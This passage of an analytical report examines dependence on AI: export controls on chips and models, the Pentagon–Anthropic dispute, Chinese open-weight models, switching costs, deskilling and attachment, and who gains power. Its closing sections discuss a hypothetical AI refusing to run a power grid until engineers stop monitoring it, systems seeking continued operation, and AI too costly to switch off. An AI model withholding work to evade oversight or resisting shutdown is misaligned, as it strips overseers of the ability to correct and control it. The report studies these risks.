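| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Smaller clouds, or one's own data centre | Months, or years if the user has to build |
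| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | One another, and open-weight models | Days to months |

The layers are positively connected, because a developer needs all of them at once. Within a layer, how much buyers compete depends on whether a supplier can serve them all. A chip that Nvidia sells to one buyer is unavailable to the next, so when chips are scarce, buyers compete the way the two end positions in a three-position line compete to trade with the middle one. A developer with enough computing power can sell the same model to any number of customers, so customers rarely have to outbid each other for it.

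### Chip controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to sell one of these, the H20, to China. It relented in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the sales revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering those sales case by case.

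A government that takes a share of each sale uses its position to raise money, and it gives up that money if it later blocks the sales for political reasons. China responded with a balancing operation, steering companies away from the H20. This gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which should eventually improve China's alternatives, but it left Chinese developers with less computing power in the meantime.

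The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies American competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the United States and its allies still hold the important chokepoints. It says China can't make frontier chips in the quantity or quality it needs, so its developers rely on foreign cloud computing and their models lag. The committee complains that Washington has not made full use of this dependence.

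Chinese developers have found partial substitutes at other layers. By renting computing power abroad, they can use chips they may be unable to buy. Many have also focused on models that need less computing power, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. American federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce some of the models' abilities. Each of these methods shifts the dependence rather than ending it. For example, a developer that copies American models still depends on American models being better than its own.

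AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. A lead of about four months is hard to interpret because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI becomes decisive. Farrell described the reasoning behind them in Programmable Mutter in 2025. According to that reasoning, if the United States first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, and that system could then improve itself, it would hardly matter that China had meanwhile learned to make its own chips. Farrell doubted that AGI was close and that anyone could control future technologies so tightly. Rapid progress since then has weakened the first doubt,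 but the second has held up better because open-weight models follow the leading models so closely.

Export controls also leave out part of what makes AI useful. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional advisory commission USCC, distinguishes the chips used to train frontier models from the data that companies gather by using AI in factories, logistics and robots. The commission considers export controls poorly suited to this data, where China's manufacturing base gives it an advantage.

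### Cutting off a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific models instead of chips. As Anthropic understood it, officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

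The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

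This shows how quickly a government can close a service run by a company under its jurisdiction, but it shows much less about how far anyone depended on it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and they could still use other developers' models. Americans lost access too. Washington demanded nothing of the countries affected, so the episode was not an attempt at coercion.

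Europeans still took it as evidence of what Washington could do. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quoted "wake-up call" in its headline. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, replied that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

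The US government and Anthropic each needed something from the other in their dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the talks failed and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

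The Pentagon had an outside option, because it had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same summer. Replacing Claude in systems that already used it would still take work. Anthropic stood to lose its Pentagon contract, and the designation also put its sales to other companies at risk. The Pentagon could threaten those sales because its contractors depend on it for business.

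Lawler distinguishes withholding a benefit from punishing. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, it would have withheld a benefit. Whether the designation also punished Anthropic depends on its purpose, and Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was retaliating for the company's speech. The Pentagon had made two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful.

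On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. Both rulings could stand because they concern different laws.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. This kind of dependence is unusual because a developer that runs or updates a model may be able to change what the model refuses to do while the customer is relying on it. A lorry maker can stop supplying parts, but it usually can't change how the lorry drives after the sale. The worry is reasonable, but switching to another developer that keeps control of its model would not remove it. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy that only it could alter, though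 it would still depend on how the developer had trained that copy.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

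If the ruling stands, other AI companies that sell to the Pentagon will have more to fear from refusing its terms, because they could be designated and lose business from other customers as well as the contract in dispute.

### American firms and Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models to telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

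The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from China's Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified the underlying model (Prokerala, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

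Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the time needed to replace a model measures their dependence better than spending does. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take an estimated six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The Huawei comparison therefore fits DoorDash's use of that one model much better than its other uses.

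The chairmen stressed that the terms were changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, which may not continue. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies describes this as China's usual way of eliminating competition.

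### Does a downloaded model create dependence?

A developer can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new versions or charge more for them. A user therefore stands to lose the difference in value between the developer's future versions and the best alternative, plus the cost of switching.

Suppose a model is worth $1 million a month to a company that needs six months to replace it. If the company uses the model through the developer's online service and loses access, it may lose $6 million before the replacement is ready. If the company runs a downloaded copy, it can keep using that copy in the meantime and lose only the improvements it would have received. In Keohane and Nye's terms, downloading greatly reduces the company's sensitivity but may leave it somewhat vulnerable if the old model becomes outdated.

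Counting Chinese developers can understate that vulnerability. A company that loses updates from one can turn to another, but all of them answer to the same government. If Beijing restricted every developer at once, DoorDash's 25 model families would stop being alternatives to each other, much as B and C do when they form a coalition in Emerson's example.

Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that run on computers abroad, but not technology already in the public domain or access through websites, apps and other online services.

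The proposed controls thus fall on the form of export that Beijing can't reverse. A Chinese developer that provides a model online can see how foreigners use it and cut them off, but one that releases the weights can do neither. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one reason for the controls and may not have had this advantage in mind. It also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. So far Beijing seems to be supervising open releases without ending them.

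A downloaded model may still favour its developer's interests. The chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. This resembles the appeals court's concern about Anthropic, except that a Chinese developer can't alter a copy on Airbnb's servers. Airbnb may still be unable to detect everything that training put into the model. Such influence could matter even if the user could immediately switch to any of several good alternatives, so it is only partly a matter of dependence.

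### Attempts to depend less

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. These would give European developers an alternative to American clouds. The centres will probably still use Nvidia chips made by TSMC, and much of the developers' dependence would therefore move from cloud providers to chip suppliers.

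That move would still make Europe less sensitive to a sudden cut-off, as downloading weights does. An American cloud company can close a customer's account in a day, but chips already in a European building would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling new ones. Europe would then have a few years to find other chips before its own became outdated.

Computing centres alone would not have helped anyone in June, because Anthropic did not let customers download Fable 5. Europe also needs models it can run in them. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, training code and data. The model is an alternative for anyone willing to accept a less capable system.

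Europe has its own chokepoint in ASML. The Dutch government could in principle threaten to withhold EUV machines from American chipmakers, but the machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over them too. Such a threat would also hurt TSMC's customers everywhere, including in Europe.

The United States is trying to reduce its own dependence on Chinese models. The chairmen want to build American open-weight models, require a list of the models used in each product, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

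Banning Chinese models before a good American substitute exists would remove an alternative and leave the affected companies more dependent on a few American developers. The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

### Where AI differs from SWIFT

A company that switches AI models can still deal with everyone it dealt with before, unlike a bank that leaves SWIFT. If a government closed one developer's service, customers would mostly move to another developer. To deny foreigners frontier AI, the US government would have to restrict several companies, and foreigners could still use open-weight models that are a few months behind.

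Open-weight models can limit prices even for companies that never use them. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that they "don't need to win market share to set the price", which is how an outside option works in bargaining. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, switched to one after its model costs rose. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those costs pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June, so it was spending $1.50 to earn each dollar. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that Harvey could leave its earlier suppliers, but not that they were exploiting it, since heavier use may explain much of the rise in costs.

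The companies at each layer also have aims that may conflict with their government's. Nvidia has pressed for permission to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic gave up business with the Pentagon rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. In October 2026 Meta released a frontier model as a closed product. Three days later it published the weights of another model, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. Foreigners who downloaded those weights can keep using them whatever Washington later decides.

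## What makes it costly to stop relying on an AI system?

A company that can choose among several good AI models may still lose a lot by leaving the one it uses. Its *switching cost* is everything it would lose by moving to another supplier, including money, data, skill and time. This cost currently looks modest for most firms. It can be much higher for people who have lost a skill or become attached to a particular model.

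### Low prices first, higher prices later

Emerson counted the costs of an alternative towards dependence and compared them to what economists call opportunity costs. Economists have since worked out how sellers can use such costs. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment that suits only its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. The investment may be equipment, time spent learning a product, or a preference that has grown through use.

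Their simplest model has two periods. Suppose a law firm needs an AI service for two years, and any supplier can provide it at a cost of $50,000 a year. Changing suppliers after the first year would cost the firm $20,000 in staff time and rebuilt software. In the second year a rival would charge $50,000, but switching would add $20,000, so the firm's current supplier can charge just under $70,000. Suppliers foresee this profit and compete for it, which pushes the first-year price down to $30,000. In general, if the yearly cost is c and the switching cost is s, the price is c − s in the first year and c + s in the second.

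The law firm doesn't depend on any one supplier when it first chooses, but a year later it would lose $20,000 by leaving the one it chose. Counting suppliers would not reveal this new dependence, because there are as many as before.

Over the two years the law firm pays $100,000, the same as it would without a switching cost. This result holds only if suppliers are equally efficient and the customer buys the same amount at any price. Real customers tend to buy too much while the price is low and too little once it rises. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that, on balance, switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them.

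### Hold-up

*Hold-up* occurs when one side has made an investment useful mainly in the current relation, and the other side then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day, which just covers the printer's costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500, so the publisher can break the agreement and offer only slightly more. The printer would lose almost $2,000 a day but would still do better by staying than by switching to that customer.

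The printer can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper that loses its press tonight has nothing to sell tomorrow, and a lawsuit would come too late to help. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere, usually don't.

Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly. A company may have ten AI suppliers to choose from before it adapts its software to one. If it spends $300,000 on that work and would have to redo two thirds of it for a rival, its supplier can raise prices by up to $200,000 in total before switching saves money. The company can protect itself with a long contract, a standby supplier or software that works with any model, but each of these has drawbacks. It may also accept the risk in return for an initial discount, as the law firm did.

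### Memory and data

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes each company's memory as separate, with no shared format. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other services, covers how a model accesses stored memories but not what format they should be in.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to the records of a user's past conversations with an AI system. They argue that users come to value this history, and that no rival can offer it if users can't transfer it. They also expect people who keep asking an AI system what they decided last time to lose confidence in managing without it. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't support it with measurements.

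Moving has since become easier. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool for importing memories into Claude, and on 26 March Google released one for Gemini, according to Machine Herald (2026), which found no comparable tool from OpenAI at the time. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) explains that users can ask their old assistant to summarize what it has stored and paste the summary into Gemini, or upload a file containing their full chat history.

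An experiment on memory suggests that the full history is the safer choice. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 48 artificial histories, with 160 questions about each. Each model turned the histories into memories, then answered the questions from its own memories and from the other model's. When the memories were free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when they moved from one model to the other and fell by 13.3 points when they moved the opposite way. When both models recorded facts in the same fixed form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, accuracy barely changed.

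Most errors with notes came from facts the first model had left out. Rewriting the notes without the original history never raised accuracy to 90 percent of what the new model achieved with its own notes. Rewriting them with the original history reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The models behind commercial assistants are much larger and probably take better notes, but no model can recover a fact that is missing from the summary it receives.

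Moving a long conversation to a new supplier also takes extra computing. A supplier that has already processed the conversation can store the result and reuse it, while a new one has to start again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference for a small model on a laptop. For a conversation of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a fresh request took 48.1 seconds and a repeated one took 0.21 seconds. The fresh request cost 237 times as much, but still less than a tenth of a cent. Larger models cost more to run, but the user pays this cost mainly once, because the new supplier can store its own result.

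### Software built around one supplier

A company that has built a model into its products needs to check that a replacement works as well. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes this work for a commercial question-answering system. The new model's answers had to remain good enough for existing customers and arrive quickly in every region, without a large rise in cost. Public tests of models may be a poor guide because they don't always match what a business needs.

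Companies face much of this work even if they never change suppliers. In the same case study, a move to a new model was needed roughly every 12 months because old models were retired. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations from retired models came after the model had stopped working. Late moves were more common when the supplier gave less notice.

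Retiring a model can weaken a supplier's hold on its customers. Suppose a company would spend $60,000 moving to its supplier's next model and $80,000 moving to a rival's. While the old model remains available, the company can avoid both costs by keeping it. Once the old model is about to be retired, the company has to move either way, and moving to the rival costs only $20,000 more.

AI coding tools may also tie their users to a supplier without anyone deciding to do so. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested three models on software projects where the first file already used a particular provider's services or the prompt named them. The models mostly chose the same provider in later files, although the tasks didn't require it. They followed the first choice more often when it was their own provider, by 28 and 20 percentage points in two versions of the test. A company that accepts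 such code may not find out how much it relies on one provider until it tries to leave.

The cost of replacing a model depends heavily on how a company uses it, which is why DoorDash's estimates for its Chinese models differed so much.

### Losing the ability to work unaided

A programmer who can no longer write code alone can still choose among several coding tools, so losing a skill creates little dependence on any one supplier. But it removes an outside option, doing the work themselves, which makes people more dependent on AI suppliers as a group.

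The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during examinations of the bowel. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

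| Examinations | Number | Share finding an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided examinations was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to AI prompts become less attentive without them.

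Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI beforehand, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, who researches medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may miss more. Osmani also doubted that experienced doctors would lose skill within three months. The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that, which supports the critics. The study is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose.

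A lost skill also matters less if the substitute is always available. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They don't consider this disempowering in itself. For a theory of power, the important question is whether anyone could switch the satellites off.

### Attachment to a model

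OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected, and some said it was like losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

GPT-5 came from the same company and did better on most tests, but for these users it was a poor substitute. We can't tell from the protests how many people felt this way, or how many had simply built their work around the old model. The 0.1 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because people on the free service could no longer choose GPT-4o. But it probably represents hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

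Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, found similar attachments among users of Claude. In 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment, people most often treated the AI system as a therapist or romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to keep their companion the same between conversations. A user could take such a file to another supplier, but it may not reproduce what the user was attached to, because most of the attachment was to the AI system itself and not to a character the user had invented.

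### How common is dependence?

*Who's in Charge?* also offers the largest measurement of reliance. The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest for signs of reliance. Anthropic published these rates:

| Level of reliance | What the conversation suggests | Frequency |
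|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user checks with AI out of habit, or is uneasy without it, but copes | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user cannot function without AI | About 1 in 2,500 |

These are shares of conversations, not of people, so someone who talks to Claude 30 times a day counts 30 times but may mention needing it in only one conversation. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn mild reliance into moderate. The study also misses people who depend on AI without saying so, such as an accountant who could no longer finish the month's work without it.

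Heavy use doesn't necessarily make an assistant hard to give up. Someone who consults three assistants 50 times a day may lose almost nothing if one closes, while someone who uses one assistant once a week may have nobody else to talk to. Sharma and colleagues come close to measuring this difference because they also looked at what other support people had. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter of users had no working support from family, friends or professionals, or had rejected it. Most had some support, with gaps that AI filled. A smaller group had strong support but still relied heavily on AI.

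Most surveys measure use. In spring 2025 the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly. But 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with the companion, so for most of them it added to human company rather than replacing it.

Surveys of firms have the same limitation. For a January 2026 report, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in their products or operations, according to The Decoder. That figure doesn't show how many of the companies would struggle to replace those models.

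### Evidence against strong lock-in

The same survey found that 81 percent of companies used three or more families of models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*. This should make leaving a supplier easier. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning a new product from costs that recur with every move, such as returning rented equipment. A company that already uses another supplier's models doesn't have to learn them again when it switches.

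However, three suppliers aren't always alternatives to one another. The companies tended to use OpenAI for general chat and customer support, and Anthropic for writing software and analysing data. A company that has adapted each task to a different supplier may depend on all three.

a16z itself argues that switching costs are rising and that early suppliers keep their advantage. It is an investor in OpenAI, which has the most established customers. Its evidence is that many of them still use older OpenAI models because these "work well enough". Satisfied customers and trapped ones look the same in such figures, because both stay. One would have to see who leaves after a price rise or when a better rival appears. Harvey, the legal software company, moved to a model it built on a Chinese one when its costs rose. Anthropic's share of companies in the survey also grew quickly after May 2025,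 to 44 percent, though some of them will have added Anthropic without dropping anyone.

Technical differences between suppliers are fairly small. Most assistants have a text box to type in, and many suppliers accept API requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. A developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code, although testing the result takes longer.

Falling prices are only weak evidence that customers aren't locked in. If the yearly cost of serving the law firm dropped from $50,000 to $30,000, its supplier could cut the second-year price from $70,000 to $50,000 and still charge $20,000 more than a rival would. Comparing what new and established customers pay for the same service would be more informative. A supplier that publishes one price for everyone can't raise it for established customers without putting off new ones. This protects established customers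 while the market is growing fast, but the protection may weaken once most potential customers have chosen a supplier.

### What the law has changed

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets customers of cloud computing and many online software services leave with no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. The supplier must normally complete the move within a further 30 days. It may charge no more than its own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching.

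The clearest change so far came in early 2024, around the time the Act became law, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing cloud customers to transfer their data. British competition authorities were also investigating these fees, so the Act may not have been the only reason.

These rules help less with the costs particular to AI. A customer can take its records to another supplier, but it still has to test whether its instructions work as well with a different model. Since 2018, individuals in the EU have had a separate right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form. Regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company draws from that data, so the right may cover a user's conversations but not the profile an assistant has built from them.

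Commercial rivalry probably explains the new import tools better than regulation does. Farrell and Klemperer point out that compatibility reduces the advantage of having many existing customers, so a market leader often gains less from it than its challengers do. This fits what happened in March 2026, when Anthropic and Google made it easier to leave ChatGPT before OpenAI offered anything similar. Users can import a full history only if the old supplier provides a usable export. A company that becomes the market leader has less reason to maintain its export tools, and its customers may then need a legal right to their data.

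## When people depend on an AI system, who gains the power?

When people depend on an AI system, the company that runs it currently gains most of the resulting power, and the state with authority over the company can take some of that power for its own purposes. The system itself can gain little by threatening to withdraw, because the company can retrain or replace it. But heavy dependence makes a system disruptive to switch off, even if it never threatens anyone.

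### From dependence to power

A farming town depends on its river, but the river has no power over the town in Emerson's sense, because it can't demand anything. Dependence on a service gives a party power only if that party can withhold the service or make it worse. The party must also have aims of its own, or it would have nothing to demand, and it must be able to tell people what they have to do to keep the service. It must also be hard for a rival to replace.

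All four conditions are matters of degree. For a typical online AI service, they look roughly like this:

| Condition | The company | The state | The AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can withhold the service | Yes, almost at once | Yes, by giving the company an order | Only until the company retrains or replaces it |
| Can attach demands | Yes, through prices and terms of use | Yes, through laws and orders | It can state a demand but can't enforce it for long |
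| Has aims of its own | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Is hard to replace | For some users | Yes, except where foreign or open-weight models will do | No, if another model can do the work |

### The company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much the last condition matters. Anthropic could withhold Claude, and it had its own reasons for the demands it attached about military use. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were calling small defence AI companies by April.

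The Pentagon still took about eight months to leave Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk in February and planned to remove its products by the end of August. It missed that date because several systems used Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article that cites the BBC. One was Maven Smart System, a data platform on which Claude sorted and analysed information. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move of the classified work. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude delayed its departure but didn't get Anthropic the terms it wanted.

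A company can also change a service while people are relying on it. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this gives providers of AI companions a distinctive kind of power. A provider has *unilateral relationship revision power* if it can change the companion's behavior from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold it to account. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed sexually explicit roleplay from its companions. Users who had talked to theirs for months or years described them as cold, or as "a different person". In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o much more flattering, and the company reversed it within days.

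Other relationships also involve a third party, but Lange thinks none gives the third party this much control. Parents who hire a nanny can set her duties, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find someone else. A provider can replace a companion's temperament overnight while keeping its name and the record of past conversations. The user can complain to the companion, but the companion didn't make the change. Telling users about the arrangement doesn't solve the problem. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano supplies, and even if she knew this, she couldn't hold Christian responsible for them.

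Lange concludes that designing a companion to invite the expectations of a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power is wrong unless something more important outweighs that wrong. Nobody inside the conversation is bound by the companion's expressions of care, answers for what happens to the user's confidences, or can make amends after a change. The proposed remedies include advance notice of personality changes, a period in which users can opt out, independent review of major updates, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. The argument does not apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's control, because no outsider can rewrite it.

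The power to revise a system is not quite power in Emerson's sense, because a provider has it even over a user who could leave tomorrow without regret, and can use it without getting the user to do anything. Replika's owner, for example, changed the companions and asked for nothing in return. The power to revise becomes power over the user in Emerson's sense when the provider can charge for undoing the change and the user would rather pay than leave. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. But the protests had also influenced OpenAI's decision, so a provider that users can't confront inside the conversation may still have to answer to them outside it.

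### The state

A government can use people's dependence on an AI company if it can tell the company what to do. The government may be harder to escape than the company, because it can give the same order to every supplier in its territory.

However, a government that threatens to close a service has to consider its own citizens. When the American order of June 2026 closed Claude Fable 5 to everyone, few customers can have relied on it yet. If the order had come two years later, American banks and hospitals might have built much of their work around it. Foreigners' dependence would then have made the threat more frightening, but Americans' dependence would have made it harder to carry out, unless the company could cut off only foreigners.

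### Could the system bargain for itself?

If the model that runs a country's electricity grid refused to work until engineers stopped monitoring it, this would resemble a strike. But an employer can't quickly change a striking worker's mind, whereas the company that runs the model can retrain it, restore an earlier version or install a different model. Lange assumes that current and foreseeable systems can't resist such changes. The public would depend on the electricity, not on the version of the model that refused to supply it.

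The threat would be more serious if engineers needed months to install a replacement, or if every available replacement would also refuse. The system would also need a goal that it would stop work to achieve. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow that a system might seek resources or continued operation to help it complete some other task, but they add that this doesn't mean every capable system will seek power or resist intervention.

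### Too costly to switch off

Dependence can protect an AI system from intervention even if the system has no aims. In an October 2026 paper on how AI could contribute to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that still has legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it. The organization finds it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative, and intervening would disrupt services that people need.

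Suppose a hospital group discovers that its AI scheduling system makes mistakes costing $200,000 a day. Switching it off would cost $10 million in cancelled operations while the staff learned to work without it. The group would save money by switching it off only if the mistakes would otherwise continue for more than 50 days. If the staff had already practised working without the system, switching it off might cost only $1 million, and the threshold would fall to 5 days.

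The scheduling system hasn't demanded anything, so it has no power over the hospitals in Emerson's sense. The company that supplies it may still gain power. A regulator that can't let the service close will find it hard to threaten the company with closure, and the company can refuse demands it would otherwise have accepted. If the system did have harmful aims, it would also have longer to pursue them, because stopping it would disrupt the hospitals.

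The Pentagon's use of Claude is a mild, real example of dependence, since officials kept using it for months after deciding to stop. They could presumably have stopped sooner with more difficulty, so the delay is evidence that stopping was difficult rather than impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki list several obstacles besides cost. People have to notice the problem, trace it to the right components and have the authority to isolate them. Other copies of the system may still be running, and people may already have acted on its output. The framework is useful for planning, but it doesn't measure how often these obstacles arise.

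### When institutions need people less

Power also depends on how much institutions need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people partly because they could not work without them. AI could end that need without any system trying to seize control. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and states need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. People can therefore influence them by striking, voting or spending their money elsewhere, and institutions have reason to keep people healthy and educated even when nobody protests.
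2. AI does more of the work at lower cost. Firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that don't, and people invest less in skills that they expect machines to replace.
3. People lose wages and, with them, influence as consumers. In the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending to about 70 percent.
4. States collect more of their revenue from AI and less from workers. AI also replaces officials, police and soldiers, who could have refused an order.
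5. People turn to the state for an income, so they depend on it more just as it comes to depend on them less.
6. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that have grown rich from AI, for example, can lobby against rules that would protect human work.

In Emerson's terms, citizens' power over the state equals the state's dependence on them. Suppose, for illustration, that the state and its citizens depend on each other equally, at 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. If AI reduces the state's dependence to 3 and public payments raise the citizens' dependence to 9, the state gains a power advantage of 6, even without a coup or an end to elections. Redistribution might therefore keep people fed without restoring their influence.

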